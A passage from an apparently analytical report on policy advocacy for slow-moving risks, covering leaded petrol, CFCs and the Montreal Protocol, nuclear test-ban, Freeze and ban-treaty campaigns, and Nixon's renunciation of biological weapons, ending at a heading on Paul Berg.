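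Critics said that Needleman hadn't properly allowed for differences between the children's families. In 1991 two psychologists whom lead companies had hired as expert witnesses accused him of scientific misconduct. Investigators found errors but no misconduct. The accusation took up years of his time, but it came too late to delay the main reductions in the lead added to petrol. The lead content of leaded petrol fell from about 1 gram per gallon in 1981 to less than 0.1 grams in 1987.

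Cars and health also both influenced those later cuts. According to EPA Journal (1985), the EPA made its 1985 decision partly because drivers were putting leaded petrol in cars designed for unleaded and people were tampering with engines. The same issue covers the growing health evidence, the close relationship between lead in petrol and lead in blood, and the agency's analysis of costs and benefits. A complete ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles followed in 1996, when little of it was still in use.

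Neither Patterson nor Needleman was a champion as defined earlier, because the public hardly knew them and they led no broad coalition. Lead is therefore a decent counterexample to the claim that governments never act without a champion. It gives less support to the hope that good evidence will be enough, since the first rule came from a technical problem with car exhausts. A famous advocate might have got governments to act in the 1960s, although Hamilton's eminence hadn't helped much in 1925. The campaign also never had to continue without both men, since Patterson died in December 1995, weeks before the final ban, and Needleman lived for two decades after it.

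### Who saved the ozone layer?

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what happens to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers then used in aerosol cans and refrigerators. CFCs react with very little, which makes them safe to handle but also lets them survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere. Strong ultraviolet light there breaks off a chlorine atom, which starts two reactions:

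*Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂*

*ClO + O → Cl + O₂*

The chlorine is free again after the second reaction, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. CFCs also last for decades, so the damage would continue long after factories stopped making them. When Molina and Rowland published, nobody had yet observed any such damage.

Rowland and Molina called for an end to the release of CFCs, and Rowland kept making the case for more than a decade while the industry dismissed the theory as unproven. Many American consumers gave up aerosols before the government restricted them. The National Academy of Sciences broadly supported the theory in 1976, and the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. Spray deodorants were easy to replace, but refrigeration, air conditioning and foam still depended on CFCs, and world production rose again in the 1980s.

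Other scientists were close to the same discovery. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had already shown that chlorine could destroy ozone, and James Lovelock had detected CFCs in air far from any factory. Someone would probably have put these findings together within a few years. It is less certain that this person would also have campaigned as long as Rowland did.

Chemists could not make governments negotiate, and much of that work fell to Mostafa Tolba, an Egyptian microbiologist who headed the UN Environment Programme until 1992. His agency brought experts from different governments together in 1977 and kept them meeting through the early 1980s, when many governments had little interest in further controls. In March 1985 they produced the Vienna Convention, which committed countries to cooperate on research but did not require them to cut CFCs. During the talks that followed, Tolba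 met privately with the heads of important delegations and offered compromise texts. He was a policy entrepreneur in nearly every respect, though few people outside the negotiations would have recognised his name.

In the negotiations over CFCs, the American delegation, led by Richard Benedick, wanted deep cuts, while the European Community preferred something closer to a cap on production. In September 1987 they agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, gave developing countries ten extra years, and provided for regular reviews of the science. Governments could therefore start with a compromise and tighten it later without negotiating a new treaty, which made the policy less dependent on any advocate continuing to campaign.

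British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985. Although it resembles a typical focusing event, its influence on the Montreal agreement is unclear. When the delegates met in Montreal, scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole, and Benedick later wrote that the negotiators had not discussed it. The hole may still have made ministers at home more willing to accept a deal, but any such effect is difficult to separate from that of the scientific assessments published around the same time.

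DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, resisted regulation for most of the decade before 1986, when its managers came out in favour of international limits. By then the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had sued the EPA and won a timetable for deciding on further controls. DuPont faced possible American rules that wouldn't bind its European competitors. It could develop substitutes, but these would cost more than CFCs, so customers had little reason to buy them while CFCs stayed legal. These commercial reasons are enough to explain the change, whether or not the science also persuaded anyone at the company. DuPont did not promise to stop making CFCs until 1988, after the treaty.

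Different people did most of the tasks on the earlier list. Rowland and Molina identified and explained the danger, Tolba brought the governments together, and the negotiators designed a rule that could survive disagreement. This is close to what Haas would expect of an epistemic community, except that a lawsuit and a company's commercial interests also helped. Governments agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely and continued to strengthen the treaty after Tolba left his post.

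### From warning to binding rule

How quickly governments acted depends a good deal on which warning and which rule one picks.

| Danger | Warning | Binding rule | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDT | Scientists' first warnings, about 1945 | US ban on most uses, 1972 | 27 |
| DDT | *Silent Spring*, 1962 | US ban on most uses, 1972 | 10 |
| Leaded petrol | Deaths at Bayway, 1924 | First US health rule, 1973 | 49 |
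| Leaded petrol | Patterson's paper, 1965 | First US health rule, 1973 | 8 |
| Leaded petrol | Patterson's paper, 1965 | US ban for road vehicles, 1996 | 31 |
| CFCs | Molina and Rowland's paper, 1974 | US aerosol ban, 1978 | 4 |
| CFCs | Molina and Rowland's paper, 1974 | Montreal Protocol signed, 1987 | 13 |

The time each measure took is weak evidence of whether champions matter, because a limit on lead, a ban on a pesticide and an international treaty are not equally hard to obtain. Someone who believes in champions could compare the 10 years for DDT with the 31 for lead. A sceptic could point out that the first health rule on lead came eight years after Patterson's paper, two years less than DDT took.

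All three campaigns also ended in regulation, so, like most published cases of advocacy, they can't show how much an advocate improves the odds.

The three cases aren't independent. *Silent Spring* contributed to the environmental movement, which held the first Earth Day in April 1970. The event put pressure on politicians, and the Nixon administration set up the EPA later that year. The EPA then regulated lead and took part in the aerosol ban. If the movement would have been much weaker without Carson, she deserves some credit for the action on lead and aerosols, even though it came after her death. Lead would then be a less clear example of success without a champion than it first appears.

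Each product was also replaceable. Farmers had other insecticides, refiners could make unleaded petrol and chemical companies could develop alternatives to CFCs. Without substitutes, governments might have found all three bans much harder to adopt, however well known the advocate. These cases therefore don't show whether a champion would make up for the lack of a substitute.

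## Nuclear weapons: from Szilard to the ban treaty

Nuclear weapons are a harder test for an advocate than DDT or aerosol sprays because no government that has them seems to believe anything else could replace them. They are also a slow risk in both senses, since fallout from tests built up for years in soil, milk and children's bones, and a few people foresaw nuclear war before the weapons existed. Four campaigns to restrain these weapons relied on individuals to very different degrees. The earliest was nearly a one-man effort, and the most recent has changed its leader with little visible effect.

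### Leo Szilard, 1933 to 1945

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to England after Hitler took power, thought of a way to release the energy in atomic nuclei. If a neutron could make a nucleus give off two neutrons, those two could do the same to two more nuclei, and the process would grow by itself. The reaction dies out if each nucleus sets off fewer than one other on average. From a single split atom, about 80 doublings would split every atom in a kilogram of uranium-235, and in a bomb those doublings would take less than a millionth of a second.

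Szilard applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep it secret. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that Szilard warned officials the reaction might lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. But he didn't know which element would sustain the reaction, because nobody discovered fission, the splitting of uranium, until December 1938. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, says in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014) that people at the time took Szilard for something of a crank, perhaps accurately.

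Katja Grace conducted that interview for a 2015 case study, *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons*, which asked whether Szilard had really foreseen a danger and reduced it. According to the summary in *New report*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), she credits him with several important correct predictions but finds that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. MIRI notes that nobody separately vetted her conclusions. Noticing the danger five years early therefore achieved little by itself, though it left Szilard better prepared than anyone else when the news of fission arrived.

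By then he was in New York, and he tried to stop physicists in the democracies from publishing anything that would help Germany. The crucial fact was how many neutrons a splitting uranium atom gives off. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered the first appeal for secrecy with "Nuts!" but later agreed to go along with the majority of the small group involved. Under their scheme, scientists would protect their careers by still sending papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would hold the papers back while friendly laboratories exchanged copies. Leading British physicists agreed, as did Niels Bohr and a rival group in Washington.

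The French physicist Frédéric Joliot refused, and he and his colleagues published their neutron count. Grace concludes that this publication led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. Weart gives several reasons for the refusal. Joliot believed in open science, his team needed results to attract money for nuclear power, and circulated copies would probably have leaked anyway. The French also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact when, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were promoting it. Weart thinks they might have taken the proposal more seriously if it had come from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American.

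This is the best evidence in Szilard's story for needing a champion, since he had the argument but lacked the standing. It is also an unusually demanding case, because the plan needed everyone to cooperate. One person could end the secrecy by publishing, whereas a law can pass with the support of about half the legislature. If, for illustration, ten laboratories were each 90% likely to cooperate, independently of one another, the chance that all ten would do so would be only about 35%.

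Self-censorship nevertheless became fairly complete in 1940, after war began. Physicists then withheld results including the discoveries that carbon could be used in a reactor and that reactors could produce plutonium. Grace thinks Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, though this may not have mattered much because it fell far behind for other reasons. Wellerstein considers the secrecy campaign Szilard's most important legacy. It began as a private understanding and became a screening system at the journals, then government secrecy and finally army secrecy. The system didn't depend on Szilard, and it lasted much longer than its founders had expected or wanted.

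Szilard is better known for drafting a letter to President Roosevelt in the summer of 1939, warning that Germany might build an atomic bomb. He asked Albert Einstein to sign it because, according to *How Albert Einstein Helped Blackmail President Roosevelt Over Manhattan Project Funding*, he feared that officials would ignore someone as obscure as himself. Roosevelt's adviser Alexander Sachs delivered the letter that October, and the president set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which began with $6,000 for materials.

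Many accounts treat this as the start of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Leo Szilard*, for instance, gives him a "pivotal role" in launching it. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, disagrees. By early 1941 the committee had concluded that a bomb was possible but unlikely to be ready soon. British scientists were more optimistic, and they sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to make sure the Americans understood their conclusion. His visit convinced Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research. Bush took the work away from the committee and turned it into a bomb programme by late 1942. Grace also found no sign that the committee caused this acceleration.

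So Szilard's best-known success was in promoting the bomb, though it probably helped only a little to start the project. Wellerstein attributes the letter's fame to the government, which slipped copies into many early printings of its official history of the bomb. Few people would feel able to disagree if a celebrated pacifist had thought the bomb necessary. Officials who want to justify what they did can thus help to build a champion's reputation.

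In 1945 Szilard tried the same method for the opposite purpose. In March Einstein signed another letter to Roosevelt, asking him to hear Szilard's worries about the bomb, but Roosevelt died before he and Szilard could meet. In July about 70 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed Szilard's petition asking President Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless it had been told the surrender terms in detail and had refused them. The army held on to the petition, and there is no sign that Truman saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

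Szilard made both appeals with letters signed by Einstein, but he asked for different things. In 1939 he wanted a few thousand dollars to investigate something the president already had reason to fear, while in 1945 he wanted the government to hold back a weapon on which it had spent $2 billion. Better access might not have helped him. Vannevar Bush had as much influence as any scientist in America, and he lobbied the Secretary of War to put nuclear weapons under international control before other countries had them. That idea was common even among military men until relations with the Soviet Union broke down, and then it failed.

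Szilard did some of what a champion does, above all noticing the danger and persisting, but he had to rely on other people's names to reach decision-makers. He never became the acknowledged leader of a cause. His biographer William Lanouette attributes his obscurity to the range of his work and to his being too far ahead of his time (*William Lanouette's Interview*, Voices of the Manhattan Project).

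### The test ban, 1954 to 1963

On 1 March 1954 a hydrogen bomb tested by the United States at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific exploded with more than twice the force its designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and made all 23 of its crew ill. The radio operator died that September. The accident was about as clear a focusing event as possible, with victims newspapers could name.

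The first large response had no famous leader. Women in the Suginami district of Tokyo helped start a petition against hydrogen bombs, and organisers across Japan collected more than 30 million signatures in little over a year. Within five weeks of the accident, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. The movement therefore had a demand, a mass following and a government sponsor before the best-known Western advocates had done much.

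Those advocates then took on different tasks. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war, which Einstein signed a week before his death, and released it in July 1955 with eleven eminent signatories. The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in private from 1957. The physicist Joseph Rotblat did much of the organising. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling and his wife, Ava Helen Pauling, presented the United Nations with a petition against testing from more than 9,000 scientists. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) began in the United States in 1957, and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) in Britain the following year.

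Famous leaders didn't always unite the movement. Russell was CND's first president, but he resigned in 1960 after a quarrel over mass civil disobedience and helped found a more militant group, the Committee of 100. CND continued its marches without him. Russell was good at attracting attention and reaching foreign leaders, but somebody less sure of his own judgement might have been better at holding CND's coalition together.

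Meanwhile, scientists were measuring the fallout. Strontium-90, one of its components, behaves chemically like calcium, so it passes from grass to cows to milk and ends up in children's bones and teeth. A citizens' committee in St Louis collected baby teeth from local families. Its first results, which Louise Reiss published in *Science* in 1961, showed that strontium-90 had risen as testing increased, a finding that could alarm parents whether or not they had an opinion on military strategy.

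The measurements alone did not settle what governments should do, and the physicist Edward Teller became the leading advocate of continued testing. He had helped Szilard with the 1939 secrecy campaign and later did much to create the hydrogen bomb. In 1957 he and two colleagues told President Eisenhower that further tests would produce weapons with very little fallout. He debated Pauling on television in 1958. He also argued that the Soviet Union could hide tests by setting off bombs in large underground caverns.

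Pauling and Teller disagreed about how harmful small doses of radiation are, but they also measured the harm differently, Teller by the risk to each person and Pauling by the total number of deaths. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that fallout gives each person an additional one in 100,000 chance of a fatal cancer. Teller could truthfully tell an individual that this risk was smaller than many that people accept every day. Pauling could also truthfully say that it meant 30,000 deaths, since about three billion people were alive in 1960. Better data on strontium-90 would not have settled which figure the public should care about, so an effective advocate could make a real difference in this dispute.

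Teller fits the definition of a champion about as well as Pauling does, and he had better access to presidents. Since both sides had a champion, having one can't explain which side won. The result also suited Teller fairly well. The three nuclear powers negotiating in Geneva had stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States soon followed. Talks on banning all tests stalled over how many inspections each country would allow on its territory to check for hidden explosions. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven a year and the Soviets would accept three.

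The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union closer to nuclear war than they had ever been, and ten months later they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty with Britain. The proposal predated the crisis. Eisenhower had suggested ending atmospheric tests in 1959, and in August 1962 American and British diplomats had presented a draft treaty to do so. In Kingdon's terms, the proposal was ready and the crisis made governments willing to adopt it. But coming close to war doesn't reliably produce restraint, since the Berlin crisis only a year earlier had made governments less willing to limit testing.

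One advocate, Norman Cousins, played a direct part in the final months. A magazine editor who had co-founded SANE, he met the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in December 1962 and April 1963, carrying messages between him and President Kennedy. He also encouraged Kennedy to make a conciliatory speech, which Kennedy did that June, and later helped organise a public campaign for the treaty. Teller testified against the treaty, but the Senate approved it 80 to 19. Cousins acted as a policy entrepreneur, using access that Pauling, whom many officials distrusted, did not have.

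The historian Lawrence Wittner argues in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997) that public protest did a great deal to bring about the moratorium and the treaty. The treaty's terms seem to support him, since it banned the tests that alarmed the public, those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed underground tests. Verification also explains these terms, however, because countries could detect atmospheric tests from a distance, so a ban on them needed no inspectors. Protest probably explains why leaders wanted a test ban at all, and the dispute over inspections explains why the ban was only partial.

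The treaty dealt with the accumulating harm from fallout, but much less with the war that Russell and Einstein had warned about. Most of the world's nuclear tests took place after 1963, nearly all of them underground. As fallout declined, the public lost interest, and SANE and CND both shrank. Governments did not adopt a treaty banning all tests until 1996, and nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so or have withdrawn their ratification, as The Korea Times reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Even so, fewer than a dozen of the more than 2,000 tests since 1945 took place in the past three decades.

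The partial ban came nine years after the *Lucky Dragon* incident, and the campaign for it continued after Einstein died and Russell broke with CND. Pauling's petition was important in showing that scientists were worried, but he shared the work behind the treaty with Japanese petitioners, dentists' patients in St Louis, diplomats and Cousins. The treaty is easy to remember as his achievement because the Nobel committee announced his Peace Prize on 10 October 1963, the day it came into force.

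### The Freeze, 1980 to 1987

Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, learned about the arms race while working as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm. In 1980 she wrote a short document called *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*. It proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with new missiles and aircraft designed mainly to carry them.

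A freeze appealed to people because anyone could understand it. Arms control treaties set different ceilings for different kinds of launcher, and few people outside government could judge whether a particular ceiling was a good one, but a town meeting could vote on a freeze. Forsberg argued that the two arsenals were roughly equal, so neither country would lose by stopping, and that a ban on new missiles would be easier to verify than a limit on their number. The Reagan administration replied that a freeze would make Soviet advantages permanent, especially in medium-range missiles aimed at Europe, and leave Moscow with little reason to accept reductions.

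Other people turned the document into a campaign. In November 1980 Randall Kehler and fellow activists put the proposal on the ballot in western Massachusetts, where it passed in 59 of 62 towns, including most of the towns Ronald Reagan carried the same day. About 160 Vermont town meetings endorsed it in March 1982. Religious and peace groups spread it through their members, and the physician Helen Caldicott was probably a better-known speaker than Forsberg. On 12 June 1982 between 700,000 and a million people rallied in New York, and that autumn voters approved the freeze in every state where it was on the ballot except Arizona.

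Congress was less enthusiastic. In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes. It passed a version on 4 May 1983 by 278 to 149, but only after adding a condition that would end the freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a reasonable time. The resolution would not have been binding, and later that month the House voted to fund the MX, a new nuclear missile that the freeze would have stopped. The Senate rejected the freeze in October by 58 to 40. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states, although about three-quarters of Americans told pollsters they favoured a freeze. Many voters evidently agreed with Forsberg but did not care enough about a freeze to vote against Reagan.

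The campaign did not achieve what it demanded. Whether it changed Reagan's policy in other ways is disputed, because he opposed most existing arms control at first but in December 1987 signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles.

In *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), Wittner argues that protest in America and Europe pushed Reagan into negotiating and softened his language, and that Western peace campaigners and scientists influenced the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Jeffrey Knopf makes a narrower case in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), arguing that protest affects whether an American government seeks talks. He describes three ways this can happen: politicians may fear losing votes, members of Congress may form new alliances, and officials who already favour talks may gain influence over colleagues who don't.

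David Meyer's *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) is more pessimistic. He argues that Reagan's early policies created the freeze movement by frightening the public and driving arms control experts out of government and into opposition. Established politicians then adopted the freeze in a form that committed them to very little. The administration had to return to more conventional arms control, but most of the weapons programmes continued.

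Other historians explain Reagan's change of approach differently. Paul Lettow, in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), argues that Reagan hated nuclear weapons long before the freeze. Beth Fischer's *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) dates the change to January 1984 and connects it to frightening events the previous autumn, including Able Archer, a NATO exercise that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations to attack. Reagan had also watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, and wrote in his diary that it left him depressed.

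The order of events fits Knopf's version best. Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution in March 1982, and Reagan proposed talks on reducing long-range weapons two months later. The INF Treaty came more than four years after the Senate vote, when the Freeze campaign had shrunk so much that it was merging with SANE. It also followed large concessions by Gorbachev. Protest may therefore help explain why Reagan was negotiating, but it doesn't explain well why he got an agreement. The huge European demonstrations of 1981 probably mattered more to the INF Treaty than anything Forsberg did, because Reagan proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles only weeks after them.

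The campaign may also have helped prompt a missile defence plan that its members hated. Reagan announced the plan, which became known as Star Wars, in March 1983 with Teller's encouragement. It offered a frightened public an alternative to the freeze. Political advantage was probably only one of Reagan's motives, since he had been interested in missile defence for years.

Forsberg came close to being a champion, because she wrote the demand that united the movement and remained one of its recognised leaders. She worked on disarmament until her death in 2007, but that was not enough to keep the campaign going once negotiations resumed and the public grew less afraid.

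### The ban treaty, 2007 to the present

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) began as a coalition in Australia in 2007 and now has hundreds of partner organisations. Its founders came from a doctors' group and modelled it on the campaign against landmines. They wanted governments to talk less about military strategy, where the nuclear powers have most of the expertise, and more about what nuclear weapons do to people, which any country can discuss.

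ICAN could not call a vote itself, so it needed friendly governments. Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons in 2013 and 2014. Supporters then went to the UN General Assembly, which can start negotiations by majority vote. The usual forum, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, works by consensus, so any nuclear power could have blocked the talks there. This choice of forum is an example of the venue shopping that Baumgartner and Jones describe, and it was probably the campaign's most important decision.

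Elayne Whyte Gómez, a Costa Rican diplomat, chaired the negotiations on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. On 7 July 2017, 122 countries voted for the treaty, the Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. No nuclear-armed state took part. The treaty forbids its members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It came into force in January 2021, after 50 countries had ratified it.

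Survivors could speak about a mostly future danger as something that had already happened to them, which professional campaigners could not do. Setsuko Thurlow, who was a 13-year-old schoolgirl in Hiroshima when the bomb fell, accepted the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for ICAN with its director, Beatrice Fihn. Survivors also seem to have influenced the treaty's text, since it requires help for victims and the clean-up of contaminated land. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a very unusual feature in Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026).

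Fihn's departure in early 2023 gives a rough test of whether the campaign depended on her. Sixty-eight countries had joined the treaty by then. Melissa Parke, a former Australian minister, took over later that year, and the total has since reached 75. The pace has slowed, but that was likely anyway because the keenest countries had joined first. During the treaty's first review conference, in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, ICAN's website featured several of its people, including Parke, its programme director and the head of its French branch, none of whom seems indispensable.

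Survivors are harder to replace. Thurlow was 94 when she addressed the conference, and few people who remember Hiroshima will be able to give such speeches for much longer. Second-generation survivors may be able to take their place. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) features Karina Lester, who speaks as one. She is an Aboriginal woman from South Australia whose father lost his sight after British nuclear tests in 1953. Listeners may find her account less powerful than an eyewitness's, but she can also describe harm that continues today.

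At the time of the conference, the treaty had 75 full members, and another 26 countries had signed without ratifying, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Together they make up just over half of the world's countries. Growth has nearly stopped. Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* already listed 74 ratifications in September 2025. All nine nuclear-armed states have stayed out: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. So have the other NATO countries, Japan, South Korea and Australia, where ICAN started. These countries all rely on American nuclear weapons for protection.

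With 39% of UN members, the ban treaty has passed Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point of about a third of states, yet there is little sign of a rush to join. Finnemore and Sikkink also stressed that some states matter more than others because their refusal defeats the purpose of the norm. For the ban treaty, those are the nine states that have nuclear weapons. ICAN assembled the countries that were easiest to persuade, which was a sensible way to get a treaty but is much less promising for eliminating warheads.

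People disagree about whether the ban treaty is worth having. The Arms Control Association accepts that it won't eliminate any weapons by itself but thinks it can make them less legitimate. NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* reports that opponents consider the ban divisive and fear that it could undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. So far there is little evidence that the ban has changed what nuclear powers do. More than 12,000 warheads remain, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor.

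### What followed people, organisations and crises

Sorting the results by cause takes some judgement, because most of them had several causes.

| Result | Individuals | Organisations | Crises and shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium committee, 1939 | Szilard, Einstein and Sachs | Little role | War in Europe |
| Secrecy among physicists, 1940 | Szilard started it | Journals, then government | War in Europe |
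| Partial test ban, 1963 | Pauling and Russell on opinion, Cousins on the final talks | SANE, CND and Pugwash | *Lucky Dragon*, then Cuba |
| House freeze resolution, 1983 | Forsberg wrote the demand | Local, religious and peace groups | Fear after US–Soviet relations worsened |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev | Peace groups, to a disputed extent | War scare of 1983, also disputed |
| Ban treaty, 2017 | None indispensable | ICAN and friendly governments | None |

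Szilard achieved the two results that owed most to a single advocate, and both suited a government preparing for war. His appeals for restraint in 1945 achieved nothing. Individuals helped the cause of restraint most at particular points, as when Forsberg found a demand that a town meeting could vote on or Cousins carried messages to Moscow. Those contributions mattered because other people built support for the cause.

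Organisations were best at winning votes. The Freeze campaign got its resolution through the House, and ICAN and its allies got a treaty through the United Nations. The ban treaty is a clear counterexample to the claim that governments will act on a slow-moving risk only if there is a champion or a disaster. However, no nuclear power gave up a weapon because of either vote.

Only the agreements of 1963 and 1987 restricted what nuclear powers could do. Each followed a nuclear scare, although the link is much clearer for the Cuban missile crisis than for the scare of 1983. In both cases, years of protest had already made an agreement politically attractive, and leaders in Washington and Moscow wanted one at the same time. ICAN has had no comparable opportunity. If one comes, the nuclear powers may well choose something more modest than abolition, as they did in 1963, and campaigners will need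 to have a similarly modest proposal ready.

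## Biological risks: weapons, gene splicing, drug resistance and mirror life

In 1969 the United States gave up germ weapons entirely without waiting for other countries to agree, which none of today's nuclear powers has done with warheads. The outsider usually credited, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, had no public following and didn't want one. Leadership took a different form in each of the other biological cases. Paul Berg, a biochemist, persuaded his field to stop a set of experiments in 1974. Rival groups of experts fought over research that makes viruses more dangerous, and none of them could speak for the rest. Britain's Sally Davies has championed action against drug-resistant infections for more than a decade, while 38 scientists jointly issued the warning about mirror life.

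### Meselson and the end of American germ weapons

In the summer of 1963, Meselson took a consulting job at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which asked him to study nuclear weapons in Europe. He knew nothing about them and asked to look at chemical and biological weapons instead. In *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, a Statecraft interview he gave at 94, he describes touring Fort Detrick, the army's biological research centre in Maryland. An officer showed him a building for making anthrax spores and explained that they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought the low cost was the problem. Few countries could afford a nuclear arsenal, so the United States had more to lose than anyone from a cheap weapon of similar power.

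Meselson wrote papers making this argument, but little came of them for several years. He was friends with Henry Kissinger, whom he knew from lunches at Harvard and a monthly arms control seminar. Soon after Richard Nixon chose Kissinger as his national security adviser, Meselson ran into Kissinger at Boston airport. Kissinger asked what he should do about Meselson's subject, and Meselson offered to write him some papers.

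The government had other reasons to reconsider these weapons. In March 1968 nerve gas from an open-air test at the army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah killed about 3,000 sheep grazing nearby. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, a review of a book by Ed Regis, doubts that this explains Nixon's decision, because the gas was a chemical weapon and Nixon renounced biological ones. The objection is fair, but officials and critics treated chemical and biological weapons as one subject in 1969, so the sheep deaths could have helped to bring about a review of both.

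Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird asked for that review on 30 April 1969. Kissinger then recommended it to the president, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Declassified papers collected in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) indicate that Laird expected growing criticism, and the Vietnam War had already made the subject awkward. By October a panel of Nixon's scientific advisers had recommended giving up offensive germ weapons and destroying the stocks. On 17 November, the day before the National Security Council was due to discuss the review, a State Department official advised the Secretary of State to support Laird, who wanted to keep only research for defence and to guard against technological surprise.

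Outsiders other than Meselson also had views. That August, Slater (1969), the president of the Salk Institute, wrote to Kissinger about a day-long meeting of 29 biologists, lawyers, disarmament experts and others on these weapons.

The armed forces also lost little by giving up germ weapons. Meselson recalls that Fort Detrick struggled to get any of the services to buy them, because a commander who doesn't know how many spores it takes to infect a person can't work out how many aircraft to send. The review in Issues in Science and Technology says instead that secret American trials had shown the weapons could kill on a vast scale, and that officials feared poorer countries would copy them. The two accounts disagree about how well the weapons worked, but both support giving them up. A country with thousands of nuclear warheads gained little from also having anthrax, and stood to lose a good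 deal if others acquired it.

Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would renounce biological weapons. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) introduces a case study that attributes the decision to international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors. That seems right. The Pentagon, the State Department and the science advisers were all moving towards renunciation, so Nixon would probably have made the decision without Meselson, though perhaps later or less completely.

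Meselson has a better claim to credit for the decision that followed in February 1970. Toxins are poisons made by living things, but chemists can make some of them too, so it was unclear whether the renunciation covered them. Nixon could give up all toxins, give up only those that came from organisms, or keep both kinds. Kissinger's paper recommended giving up only those that came from organisms. On the evening of the decision, Kissinger was phoning around for a copy of Meselson's paper, which supported a full ban, and Nixon then chose that option. Kissinger later told Meselson that the section on the president's authority and credibility was the only one that had mattered to Nixon. Meselson had built that section around a question in a *Washington Post* editorial about how a president could give up nerve gas and keep botulism.

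So Meselson's contribution was to get a journalist's point to the president on the right evening. This account depends on Meselson's memory of what Kissinger told him. The stakes were also modest, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought only one of the toxins in the American stockpile was worth further research.

Britain had already drafted a treaty against biological weapons, and the United States could support it after Nixon renounced such weapons. More than 100 countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The convention has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly built a much larger programme than the one Nixon had closed. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

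Negotiators later tried to add inspections, but the United States pulled out of the talks in 2001. Meselson blames the American drug companies' trade association, which assumed that inspections would be bad for its members. After the talks had collapsed, he asked the head of Merck, one of the largest of those companies, and learned that Merck would have welcomed inspections and had never heard from the association. An adviser with one powerful friend was much better placed to win a presidential decision than to bring together the companies and governments that inspections needed.

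The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) credits Meselson with getting more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological weapons. But he says he never wrote an article telling the public to worry about them. A germ weapon begins with somebody deciding to have one, and he feared that vivid warnings would give someone the idea. This is a serious argument against having a champion for some risks. Unlike publicity about leaded petrol, which couldn't make the petrol more poisonous, publicity about anthrax could make a reader more interested in using it.

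Meselson advises other campaigners to go to the top, though he admits that he might not have managed it without knowing Kissinger. Campaigners who have their papers ready, as he did, still can't plan on an old friend being promoted.

### Paul Berg and the halt of 1974

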